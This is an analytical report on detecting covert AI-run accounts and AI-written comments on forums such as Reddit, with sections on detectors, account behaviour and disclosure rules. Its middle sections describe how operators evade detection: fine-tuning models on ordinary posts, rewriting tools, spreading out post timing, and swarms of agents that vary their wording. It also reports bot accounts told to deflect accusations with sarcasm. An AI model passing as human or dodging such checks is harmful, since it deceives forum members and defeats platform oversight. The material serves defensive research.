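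Even the better AUROC figures say little about performance at a false positive rate that a forum could tolerate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a large share of human comments, and Hans and colleagues warn that it often has little relation to recall when the false positive rate is below 1%. Ibrahim and Zaki publish the mean and standard deviation of the Fast-DetectGPT scores, which allow a rough estimate of recall. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human comments would catch about 8% of GPT-4o's comments, 2% of Claude Sonnet 4's and DeepSeek-V3's, and 1% of GLM-5.2's, so a flag would barely help to tell GLM-5.2's comments from human ones. On posts, the same calculation gives 55% for GPT-4o and 19% for GLM-5.2. Binoculars would probably catch more of GPT-4o's comments, perhaps 30%, but only a few percent of the other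 models'.

Comments were harder to classify than posts, partly because they were shorter. The researchers asked for 120 to 300 words for comments and 250 to 450 for posts. But length can't explain the whole difference. For GPT-4o, the average AI post scored 2.5 points above the average human post on Fast-DetectGPT. The shorter length should have reduced that gap to about 1.9 for comments, but it was only 1.15. For GLM-5.2, the gap fell from 1.6 to 0.2. The capybara problem probably accounts for some of the rest, because the models were given the whole post, while the detectors were given only the reply. This would also explain why Binoculars, which corrects for an unseen prompt, did so much better on comments. A detector given both the post and the reply might do better still.

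These results are for two free methods, and Fast-DetectGPT used a small reference model from 2021. A commercial detector such as Pangram or GPTZero might have done much better on the same comments.

### Short comments and mixed writing

Suppose that each token an AI writes scores, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation above expectation on Fast-DetectGPT. Over n tokens, the total excess grows in proportion to n, but its standard deviation grows only with √n. The detector's score divides the first by the second, so it averages 0.25√n, which is 1.25 for 25 tokens, 2.5 for 100 and 5 for 400. If human scores are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of human comments. If AI scores have the same spread, that threshold catches 14% of AI comments with 25 tokens, 57% with 100 and nearly all with 400.

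Trained classifiers seem to work better on short text. On Amazon reviews under 50 words, Pangram missed almost no AI-written reviews but wrongly flagged 1.9% of human ones, about four times its rate for Amazon reviews of all lengths. At that error rate, if 2% of a forum's comments were AI-written, about half of the comments it flagged would be human-written. The 1.9% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 67 human reviews.

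A comment that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to detect. In the example above, 50 AI-written tokens on their own would score about 1.8 on average. If a person adds 50 tokens, the excess stays the same but the standard deviation grows, so the average score drops to 1.25 and the detector's recall falls from 29% to 14%. A semi-automated account could therefore be harder to detect just because its operator adds an opening and a closing remark.

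A "mixed" verdict, which some detectors now return for text that seems to be part human and part AI, doesn't prove that a person wrote part of a comment. In Epoch AI's test, models wrote all the AI passages without human help. Of the 297 AI passages written in an author's style, Pangram still called 12 mixed and GPTZero called six mixed. Neither detector gave this verdict to any of the 495 human passages, so every mixed verdict in the test went to text written entirely by a model.

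Forums also have to decide how much AI assistance to catch. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap on false positives would let light assistance pass, such as a grammar tool's corrections, because a detector is unlikely to give such text a high score. The cap would protect a member who polishes a draft, but also an operator who has a model write a comment and then rewrites half of it.

### Fine-tuned models and deliberate evasion

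Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of a particular kind of writing, as the Zurich team did for one of its conditions. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) measured how fine-tuning affects detection on X (formerly Twitter). They collected 11,000 human posts on 11 controversial topics, such as abortion and Brexit, and had models write posts taking the same positions.

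GPT-4o's usual posts were longer than people's and had far more emojis, and GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of a set that was half human and half AI. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 ordinary tweets, which cost at most $26 per model. Most of the differences from human posts nearly disappeared, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49.4%, no better than guessing. Human readers' accuracy also fell, from 61% to 54%.

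The researchers then trained a detector on output from the fine-tuned model itself, an advantage no forum would have. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 99.9% for a detector trained and tested on posts by ordinary GPT-4o. If it misclassified human and AI posts at the same rate, it would wrongly flag 28% of human posts. On a forum where 2% of posts were AI-written, 95% of its flags would then be wrong.

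A detector trained only on posts from ordinary GPT-4o did no better than chance on posts from the fine-tuned model. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's own posts in the training data with posts from a version fine-tuned on fewer tweets, accuracy fell only from about 72% to 69%. A similar substitution for a small Llama model reduced it from 86% to 78%. The GPT-4o results suggest that a forum could achieve most of the possible accuracy by fine-tuning a model on its own comments and training a detector on the output, though that accuracy would still be far too low to act on. Dawkins and colleagues conclude instead that even slight differences between models make detection unworkable.

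Posts on X are very short, and the researchers expect detectors to do better on sites with longer posts, such as Reddit. Operators may also have a reason not to fine-tune their models, since the Zurich team's fine-tuned model was less persuasive than the team's other models.

Other operators use commercial tools that rewrite AI text to get past detectors. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one. On rewritten Amazon reviews, Pangram missed 2.5% to 5%, Originality.ai 4% to 9%, and GPTZero 64% to 68%. Rewriting doesn't affect the human reviews, so with unchanged thresholds the false positive rates would stay at 0.5%, 1.7% and 2.4%. The tool also damaged some of the text. In one news passage, it added a court defeat as an explanation, the kind of mistake an attentive reader might catch.

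Epoch AI tested a simpler kind of disguise, in which a model imitated the style of a particular author. Overall miss rates were 10% to 18%, but they varied widely by type of writing. Pangram missed 25% of the scientific passages but only 4% of the blog posts, which are closer to forum writing. GPTZero missed 6% of the blog posts and Originality.ai missed 19%. Pangram's miss rate also varied by model, from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitations to 5% for those by each of the other two models.

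### A theoretical limit and the reply to it

In 2023, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection must eventually fail if models become good enough at writing like people. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text, which ranges from 0, when people and a model produce the same texts equally often, to 1, when they never produce the same text. Any detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.

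The limit follows in a few steps. At a false positive rate of f, recall can be at most f + TV, and it can never be more than 1. AUROC equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the highest possible recall over that range gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, no detector could score above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, however much data or computing power it had.

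If the total variation distance (TV) between individual human and AI comments is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 21% of AI comments. If it reached that maximum and 2% of comments were AI-written, 30% of the comments it flagged would be AI-written. Some accusations could still be reliable. For example, if a fifth of the model's comments contained something that no person would write, a detector could catch that fifth with no false positives. But a low TV can also arise because every AI comment shows slightly more of the same common habits, and then no single comment would be good evidence against anyone.

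Nobody knows the TV for real forum comments, but a measured AUROC gives a minimum. Rearranging the formula shows that TV is at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). Binoculars' result on GPT-4o's Reddit comments implies a TV of at least 0.65, and its result on GLM-5.2's implies at least 0.22. The true value for GLM-5.2 could be much higher, since a better detector might find differences that Binoculars misses. Hans and colleagues take the success of current detectors as evidence that models still imitate human writing imperfectly. This seems right for chatbots writing in their usual style, since developers train them to be helpful rather than to sound like an average forum member. The results for fine-tuned models suggest that an operator can remove much of the difference.

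Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied later in 2023 that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough text from the same source. If a habit appears in 60% of a model's comments and 40% of human ones, and the two don't otherwise differ, TV is 0.2 for one comment. For a set of 25 independent comments, all by the model or all by people, TV is about 0.69, and the ceiling on AUROC rises to 0.95. With 101 comments, the ceiling is above 0.99.

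This reply answers the claim that detection is impossible in general, but it helps little with a single comment. A longer comment provides more evidence, but less than the same amount of text in separate comments would. The reply is more useful for judging an account's comments together, provided that a model wrote all or most of them. If the owner writes some comments and has a model write others, the account is not a single source in this sense.

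### Whether accuracy has fallen as models improved

Commercial detectors have not become measurably worse at recognizing text that a model writes from a simple prompt. In July 2024, Emi and Spero reported that Pangram caught all of GPT-4o's texts and 99.8% of Claude 3's at a 1% false positive rate. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of text by newer models, with no false positives at a threshold of 0.5. In 2026, it missed none of Epoch AI's 297 plainly prompted passages and had no false positives. GPTZero seems to have improved. In Emi and Spero's test, it missed 10% of AI texts at a 2% false positive rate, although they were testing a competitor. In Epoch AI's test, it missed 1% and had no false positives. The three tests used different kinds of text, so small differences between their results mean little.

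The companies kept updating their detectors during this time, so the results don't show what would have happened without retraining. GPTZero says that its detector often recognizes new models without an update, and that the company releases updates to cover new kinds of text and new ways of disguising it. Emi and Spero offer some evidence for the first claim. At a 1% false positive rate, Pangram caught at least 99.6% of the text by seven open models it had not been trained on, but those models were from about the same generation as the ones it had been trained on.

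Detectors that aren't updated have done worse. Jabarian and Imas tested a free classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognize text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of human passages as AI-written. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study, which used fixed detectors, GPT-4o was the oldest of the four models and the easiest to detect, while GLM-5.2 was the newest and the hardest. Age can't be the only reason, because Claude Sonnet 4 was easier to detect than the older DeepSeek-V3, and each of the four models came from a different company.

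A better test would run one unchanged version of a detector on text from successive models by the same company. Researchers would also have to state which version they used, which they don't always do. GPTZero complains that Russell and colleagues compared their expert readers with a January 2025 version of its software without saying so in the paper.

Commercial detectors have probably held up largely because companies retrain them. Retraining should keep working for text that public models produce in their usual style, because a company can generate as much training text as it needs soon after each release. It can't do this for a model that an operator has fine-tuned privately, so detection depends on whether what the detector learned from other text still applies. In the one test of this on social media posts, GPTZero did no better than chance.

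## What account behaviour reveals

Weak evidence can add up across an account's comment history, even when no single comment exposes the operator. The amount of evidence depends on whether each new comment provides information that the earlier ones didn't.

### How evidence adds up over an account

Suppose that 2% of a forum's accounts are AI-run. A moderator reads several comments by one account, and each is three times as likely to look the way it does if a model wrote it as if a person did. The odds that the account is AI-run start at 2 to 98. If the comments are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by three, so after n comments

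odds = (2 / 98) × 3ⁿ

One comment raises the probability from 2% to 6%. Three raise it to 36%, and five to 83%.

Repeated comments in the same style are rarely independent evidence that an account is AI-run, because people have writing habits. Suppose that 60% of AI-run accounts and 20% of people write formally in everything they post. An AI-run account is then three times as likely as a person to write a formal first comment. A second formal comment adds no evidence, because anyone who wrote the first one formally would have written the second one formally too. On a forum with 200 AI-run accounts and 9,800 people, 120 of the AI-run accounts and 1,960 of the people would write this way. The chance that a formal account is AI-run is therefore 5.8%, whether it has posted one comment or a hundred. A detector that reacts to formality would flag those 1,960 people every time they posted.

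Style is limited as evidence if even a small group of people consistently write like AI-run accounts. If every AI-run account shows some trait in every comment, and so do just 1% of people, then 200 AI-run accounts share the trait with 98 people. The probability that an account with the trait is AI-run can't rise above 67%, however many comments a moderator reads. The earlier calculation, in which 25 comments made a faint habit detectable, has the same weakness because it treated human comments as independent.

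A different kind of evidence can overcome this limit. Suppose that half of AI-run accounts contradict their own life story somewhere, and that one in 200 people do too, because they joke, lie or share an account. A contradiction alone would raise the probability that an account is AI-run from 2% to 67%. Writing formally presumably doesn't make anyone more likely to claim two incompatible careers, so the two findings can be treated as independent evidence, and an account with both has an 86% probability of being AI-run.

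### Who can see which signals

Members and moderators judge an account mostly by what it posts. Reddit also knows where people connect from and how they vote.

| Signal | Members | Moderators | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up data | Account age | Account age | Email address, network address, device |
| Timing and posting rate | Public posts | Public posts, plus removed ones in their own community | All activity |
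| Life story | Public posts | Public posts and messages to the moderators | Everything the account has written |
| Votes | Totals | Totals | Who cast each vote |
| Links between accounts | Similar posts, if someone compares them | Similar posts and members' reports | Shared networks and devices, joint voting |

Since 2025, Reddit has let members hide past posts from their profile. This protects people from harassment but makes it much harder for other members to notice contradictions in an account's life story. Moderators can still see the history of people who have recently posted in their community.

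Posting rate is the easiest signal to check and probably the easiest to disguise. The Zurich team disguised it by delaying its replies. But an operator who slows down each account needs more accounts to post the same amount, and those accounts may share a network address, vote for each other or push the same message. Mainly the platform can see these signs, whereas anyone could notice a high posting rate.

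Reddit doesn't publish the details of its sign-up checks, which operators could use to evade them. It says it looks at signals from the moment someone creates an account and uses language models to find subtle patterns of coordination, according to *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Star. In the same article, the founder of a marketing startup said that some of her clients had got chatbots to cite them by creating their own subreddits. This gets around moderators, because the people who would normally investigate a suspicious account on those subreddits work for the operator.

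*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day experiment that tested how much ordinary members can learn from behaviour. It took place on a private social network with 80 bots and 225 human accounts, 86 of which were active. The bots' controller had learned by trial and error when to post, like and follow, with rewards for spreading influence and penalties when an automatic detector suspended a bot. At the end of each day, participants privately listed the accounts they suspected.

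Of the 80 bots, 42 were reported at least once, as were 35 of the 225 human accounts. That is a recall of 53% and a false positive rate of 16%. At those rates, if 2% of accounts were bots, only about 6% of reported accounts would be bots.

Accounts with more reports were generally more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of accounts with one report, 63% of those with two and 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had exactly four. The share fell to 61% among accounts with at least five reports. Participants couldn't see each other's reports, so copying doesn't explain the drop. Some human accounts may have behaved in ways that many people found suspicious. Participants also didn't get better at finding bots over the five days, during which nobody told them whether their reports were correct.

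People and software caught different bots, so combining their reports helped a little. Software trained on labelled accounts from the experiment had 83% precision and 68% recall. Adding the human reports increased precision to 87% without changing recall. La Gatta and colleagues rate another combination as the best overall, but its summary score is higher than its precision and recall allow. Precision would fall sharply on a real forum, where bots would be a smaller share of accounts. One detector in the study flagged every account and had a precision of 51%, so about half of the accounts in this comparison must have been bots. If only 2% were bots, about 12% of the accounts flagged by combining the trained software with human reports would be bots. Few forums could also train the software this way, because they would need labelled accounts from the campaign they were trying to find.

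### How covert accounts came to light

In 2020, an account called thegentlemetre used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to post for at least a week on r/AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million members. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* reports that some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes, and that it was discovered only when a user asked how anyone could write such long posts so quickly. The account posted about once a minute, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), and Gizmodo reports that long replies sometimes appeared within a minute of the question.

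The account's speed raised suspicion. Philip Winston, a software engineer, saw the user's question, read the posts and thought they sounded like GPT-3. He helped confirm this by matching their wording to a tool called Philosopher AI, whose developer then blocked the bot, according to 311 Institute.

Two years later, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a model on posts from 4chan's politics board and ran ten bots there. The model, which became known as GPT-4chan, had learned to write like the board's users, so its style was a poor clue. Posters are anonymous, but the board shows a flag for the country each post seems to come from. One bot's posts carried the flag of the Seychelles, and within days users were speculating about who could be posting so much from such a small country. The other nine bots drew much less attention.

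An operating error exposed the fox8 network on Twitter. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched for tweets containing "as an AI language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. Many of the tweets came from people quoting the chatbot. Others led to 1,140 accounts that promoted cryptocurrency websites and had apparently posted ChatGPT's refusals without anyone reading them first. The researchers named the network after one of the sites. The accounts had been posting ChatGPT's text for at most eight months when the study was published in July 2023. The detectors of the time could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones.

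Readers don't need a good ear for style to recognize a refusal. Refusals are also easy to filter out, and the Zurich researchers had planned to delete any comment that mentioned being AI-generated. Searching for refusals therefore finds careless operators but can't show how many careful ones there are. According to 404 Media's *AI is poisoning Reddit to promote products and game Google*, the founder of a company that sells covert promotion was careless in another way, posting screenshots of its own bot accounts on Reddit.

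Companies that supply models can find covert accounts from the requests that operators send to the models. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its Claude models to run more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X. The operation used Claude to decide when the accounts should like, share or comment, and what they should write. The operator also instructed the accounts to respond with humour and sarcasm if anyone called them bots. In June 2025, OpenAI described an operation, probably from China, that generated comments for Reddit and other platforms. Its operators also asked ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their work, and these reviews described how the operation ran.

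Forum members have no access to records like these, and the companies have them only for models they run themselves. Operators can avoid leaving such records by running an open model on their own computers.

Moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and do-it-yourself biology, discovered covert campaigns there in 2026 by recognizing patterns of promotion. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were trying to influence what AI tools say about their products. Accounts had been "warmed up" with ordinary posts before they promoted anything, according to Slashdot's *Companies Are Using Reddit To Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Some agencies paid real people to post. The available reports don't establish how long the campaigns had been running.

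According to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*, one moderator told reporters that "you literally just sort of know what to look for," but worried about punishing people who meant no harm. In late May, the moderators banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* says they acted because marketing was overlapping with health decisions. Banning a topic spares moderators from deciding which accounts are genuine, but honest members who want to discuss it lose out.

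It is also unclear how much of this promotion a language model wrote. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) says that marketing firms used AI agents, but people wrote some of the posts. The moderators had found coordinated advertising, which they could recognize without knowing who or what had written each post.

Artificial-sounding prose alone did not raise the first suspicion in any of these cases. Reddit's filters hid 21 of the Zurich experiment's accounts, but nobody uncovered that experiment by becoming suspicious of the writing either. The evidence therefore suggests that behaviour and operating errors expose large covert operations more often than style does.

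The evidence that behaviour exposes accounts more often than style does is much weaker for single accounts. Cases that make the news tend to involve many posts, a careless operator or both. A moderator who removes one comment because it sounds like ChatGPT doesn't make the news, and most of the moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed looked for familiar phrases. Style might expose more accounts in total, even if it exposes few large operations. Nobody has a representative list of exposed accounts, let alone of those that escaped detection.

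### What Reddit's enforcement figures measure

On 6 July 2026, Reddit announced that its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of the year. The systems also revoked nearly 2 million inauthentic votes and blocked 23 million spam views a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*.

These numbers are small compared with the site's total activity. Reddit counted 2.2 billion new posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, so 25,000 is roughly 0.2% of the daily total. Moderators removed more than 81 million items in those six months, about 440,000 a day, for all reasons, including spam. The Star reports that this was over 52% of all removals, so Reddit itself must have removed up to 400,000 items a day. The 25,000 therefore seem to be only a small part of what the company removes.

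Reddit also reported a 20% fall in users' exposure to spam, but sources disagree about the comparison period. TechWyse's *Reddit’s AI Spam Crackdown Turns Forum Seeding Into A Brand Safety Risk* and Engadget say it is the previous three months, while The Star and Social Media Today say it is a year earlier. Neither reading has clearly better support. The difference is large, because a 20% fall every quarter would compound to a 59% fall over a year.

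Like a forum's ban records, Reddit's counts of the spam it catches can't show recall, because they leave out the spam it missed. An increase in catches could mean better filters or more spam. Social Media Today interpreted the figures as a significant increase in inauthentic activity, while Reddit told Bloomberg that its tools had improved and that spam had not meaningfully increased.

The fall in exposure has a similar problem. Reddit can count views only of spam that it eventually identifies, so undetected covert accounts add nothing to the total. Measured exposure would fall if the filters removed spam sooner, but also if more spam escaped detection altogether. Regular human review of randomly chosen accounts would help distinguish the two, although reviewers would also miss some covert accounts.

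It is just as hard to determine how often Reddit restricts genuine accounts by mistake. Social Media Today reports that Reddit cut false positives by more than 40%, but Engadget gives the same percentage for a fall in exposure to harmful content. Even if Social Media Today is right, the percentage doesn't show how many genuine accounts Reddit still restricts. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily* reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, had already acknowledged in June that telling bots from people has become harder.

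### AI swarms and coordinated accounts

Platforms have often found covert campaigns because their accounts acted too much alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that language models will weaken this evidence. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm also needs little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

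Older campaigns often repeated the same text on a fixed schedule. Agents in a swarm can each use local slang and post at different times, which would get past detectors that look for synchronized activity. Memory would help each account keep its life story consistent, and a campaign spread across platforms would leave each company with only part of the evidence. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend continuous monitoring for unusual coordination. They aim to make manipulation harder to carry out and easier to discover, since they don't expect any detector to prevent it completely.

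In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous AI swarms are already running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. In these, people could choose the targets and correct obvious mistakes while models produced most of the content.

The most direct test of coordination detectors comes from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast posts to their subscribers. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted AI-written campaigns into real messages from up to 195 channels that covered conflicts in the Middle East. Each campaign had between five and 20 invented channels, which each posted ten ordinary items a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional claim. Because the researchers knew which channels belonged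 to the campaign, they could measure how well each detector ranked them above real ones.

Simple changes defeated the traditional methods:

- Matching identical text worked perfectly when campaign channels copied one another, but no better than chance when a model reworded each post.
- Looking for simultaneous posts gave an AUROC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other. When they spread their posts over six hours, the result fell to about chance.
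- Looking for shared links worked perfectly until the campaign stopped including them.

A fourth method compared posts by meaning, even between English and Russian. It ranked the campaign channels almost perfectly when each promoted its claim four times a day, whatever the wording or timing. When they promoted a vague claim only once a day, on average at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. A marketer's account that mentions a product in one of every 11 posts might be equally hard to find.

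Lowering the threshold caught more of these quiet campaigns but flagged many real channels. In the hardest case, each of ten campaign channels restated the claim in its own voice. When the detector caught eight of them, it also flagged around 30 real channels (16.6%), so only about a fifth of its flags were correct. It flagged 30% of real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but only 2% of real Palestinian and Arab channels. Some of these groups were small, but channels that relay the same sources resemble a campaign, and forum members who share a cause and read the same news might too.

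Combining several kinds of behaviour should make coordinated accounts easier to detect. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) treats detection as a test of whether a small group hidden among many accounts behaves more alike than independent accounts would. Analysing M kinds of behaviour together multiplies the minimum detectable level of coordination by 1/√M, so four kinds would halve it. The platform benefits most because it can compare votes and sign-up data as well as posts. The gain will be smaller if an operator disguises some of these signals or if several of them reflect the same habit.

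Some coordination may appear without anyone planning it. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with ten AI agents that promoted a political candidate and 40 that played ordinary users. When the campaign agents knew who their teammates were, they interacted more with one another, shared the same posts and wrote more similarly. They coordinated nearly as strongly as agents that discussed and voted on a strategy. Platforms could look for these patterns, but nobody had told the agents to hide their connections. A careful operator could withhold the list of teammates or penalize agents for acting alike.

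Detection could also become harder because ordinary members use language models. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated part of their test in a simulation where a model wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well as the campaign's. The method that compared meanings did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The campaign channels were harder to find partly because they posted more cover material than before, but the larger problem was that the ordinary channels were so similar, with a typical coordination score about 40 times that of real channels.

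A real forum is unlikely to become that uniform, because its members use different models and have different things to say. But another problem in the simulation could arise even if not everyone used AI. Some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claim in their own posts after seeing it, and the detector flagged several of them as part of the campaign. Forum members persuaded by a covert campaign could come under suspicion for the same reason.

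## Rules that require AI accounts to disclose themselves

Because covert participants are hard to detect, a forum might instead require AI accounts to identify themselves. Such a rule can come from the community, the platform that hosts it, or the law. Each kind of rule applies to different people, and someone still has to notice violations.

### Community rules

Few subreddits had any rule about AI in late 2024. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected the published rules of more than 300,000 subreddits. Among those that existed at both collection dates, 0.6% had an AI rule in July 2023 and 1.2% in November 2024. The share was much higher among the largest 1% of subreddits, where it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. About 55% of the rules banned AI content outright, 24% banned it with exceptions, and only 18% required disclosure.

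The communities where covert persuasion could do the most harm were among the least likely to have a rule about AI. Based on the study's figures, about 20% of art subreddits with published rules had one, compared with about 1% of subreddits for politics or personal support. The gap partly reflects moderators' concerns at the time, since nearly half of the AI rules were about images. The researchers didn't count rules that ban bots without mentioning AI, which may have protected some political forums.

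Members have more reason to admit using a model under a disclosure rule, which lets them keep the post, than under a ban, where they would be admitting to a violation. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has both kinds of rule. According to *UQ* (2025), its cryptography and history sites accept AI-generated content with a proper reference, while its mathematics site and Stack Overflow, the programming site, ban it.

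Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, has one of the strictest rules. Its guidelines tell members not to post "generated comments or AI-edited comments", which rules out even using a chatbot to fix grammar. The site added this rule on 11 March 2026, according to AIToolly's *Hacker News Updates Guidelines* (2026). Its moderator, who posts as dang, had earlier written that the site had never allowed generated comments, but was reluctant to add this to the formal guidelines because the area was still fuzzy and the community was coping well.

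English Wikipedia tightened its rules in the same month. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that the old guideline only prohibited generating new articles from scratch, while the new one covers any article text. Shortly before the change, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Editors may still use a model to translate articles or to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a separate ban for the discussion pages behind the articles, the part of Wikipedia most like a forum.

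Enforcing these rules requires identifying AI text. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) threatens sanctions against anyone believed to have used a model, even if their posts are otherwise acceptable. Moderators therefore don't have to prove that an answer is wrong, but they still have to decide whether a model wrote it. *SOGPTSpotter*, a 2026 paper on a detector built for the site, reports that moderators removed suspected ChatGPT answers based on the tool's output.

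The site's owner has also limited what moderators may treat as evidence. After negotiating with moderators, Stack Exchange (2023) adopted an interim policy listing signs that can't be the basis for action against a suspected AI user. The company said it was keeping the list private because it understood moderators wanted this, and it offered to publish some or all of the list if they changed their minds. Accused members therefore can't check an accusation against the list.

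### Whether bans change what people post

The best evidence that bans work comes from 18 Stack Exchange communities that banned AI answers between December 2022 and April 2023. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over about 230,000 answers and flagged 3.6% of them as AI-generated. Before the bans, the flagged share was similar in communities that later banned AI and those that didn't. Afterwards, it fell sharply in the communities with bans and rose slightly in the others.

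Some of that fall may not reflect a change in members' behaviour. Moderators also used detectors to decide which answers to remove. Deleting the answers that detectors recognized would lower the flagged share of the remaining answers, even if just as many members were using ChatGPT and the better-disguised answers stayed up. The study's detector was also designed for ChatGPT and older models. The study therefore shows that the bans reduced recognizable AI text, but not how much they reduced covert AI text.

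Ma and colleagues also compared 15 of the communities with 85 similar ones and found that the number of questions rose by 13% after a ban. The share of questions that received an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, a large drop given that the average was only 16%. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology, where the number of questions rose by about a quarter and the share with a quick accepted answer fell by 6.7 points. The researchers think people asked more questions because they valued human replies, but had to wait longer for them.

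Stack Overflow may have fared worse. *Unraveling the Impact* compared it with a programming subreddit and found that after the ban, answers became longer and received more upvotes, but people posted fewer questions and answers. The drop in posts is hard to attribute to the ban, because Stack Overflow introduced it within days of ChatGPT's release, when many programmers could start asking ChatGPT instead. The comparison with Reddit may not solve this problem, because an earlier study cited in *AI Rules?* found that ChatGPT's launch reduced the number of questions on Stack Exchange sites but not in similar subreddits.

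### Labels for permitted bots on Reddit and X

PPC Land reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a label for automated accounts on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Developers register their bots with Reddit, which marks them with the tag [App]. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the tag had already appeared on content from apps built with Reddit's developer tools, and from 31 March it also appeared on account profiles. Reddit can remove bots that break its rules and may ask suspicious accounts to show that a person is behind them.

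X labels "good bots" in a similar way, according to Powered by AI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new ‘human verification’ requirements* (2026). The label also names the account that manages the bot.

On both platforms, whoever runs an automated account must disclose that it is automated, and the platform enforces the rule. A fully automated covert account on Reddit breaks the rule because it is unlabelled. A semi-automated account probably doesn't, because the label describes how an account operates rather than who wrote its text. Someone who pastes a model's replies into Reddit by hand is not running a bot in this sense, although a subreddit's own rules may still prohibit the practice.

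Huffman said that anyone who sees the label knows they are dealing with a machine, according to Social Media Today. He also said that Reddit wants people to know when they are talking to a person. The label can identify a machine, but its absence doesn't show that an account belongs to a person, because the account's operator may never have registered.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, set out in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027. But it did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The only grace period was for machine-readable marks on AI output. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add them, according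 to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Article 50(1) comes closest to a ban on covert bots. It applies to providers, the people or organizations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. They must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, specifically include AI bots on social networks among these systems. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor an invisible watermark is enough. The system must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks, and an AI agent must disclose whom it is acting for.

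A firm that sells ready-made posting bots is clearly a provider. An organization that builds a bot for its own use can be one too, so a marketing agency that connects a language model to a set of Reddit accounts would probably have to make those accounts disclose themselves. The agency might argue that it never put the bot into service under its own name because it kept its name hidden, but it would be odd if secrecy exempted it. Supplying the underlying model doesn't by itself make a company responsible under Article 50, which covers AI systems and doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models. Reddit isn't responsible either if it only hosts the posts. The guidelines encourage but don't require platforms to preserve labels and help people recognize AI content.

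Article 50(1) also leaves out most semi-automated accounts. It covers only direct interaction with an AI system, which excludes replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. Under the guidelines, the mere possibility of human review isn't enough for this exclusion. But an employee who reads a model's replies and posts them under an invented identity seems to be exempt, although the other members are just as deceived about who wrote them.

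The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of an experiment testing whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. If the Zurich team had run its study under Article 50, it could have argued that its system was exempt as research and also that a person had reviewed every comment. The Act therefore might not have prohibited the study, which is the best-known case of covert AI persuasion on a forum, although research ethics and data protection law would still have applied.

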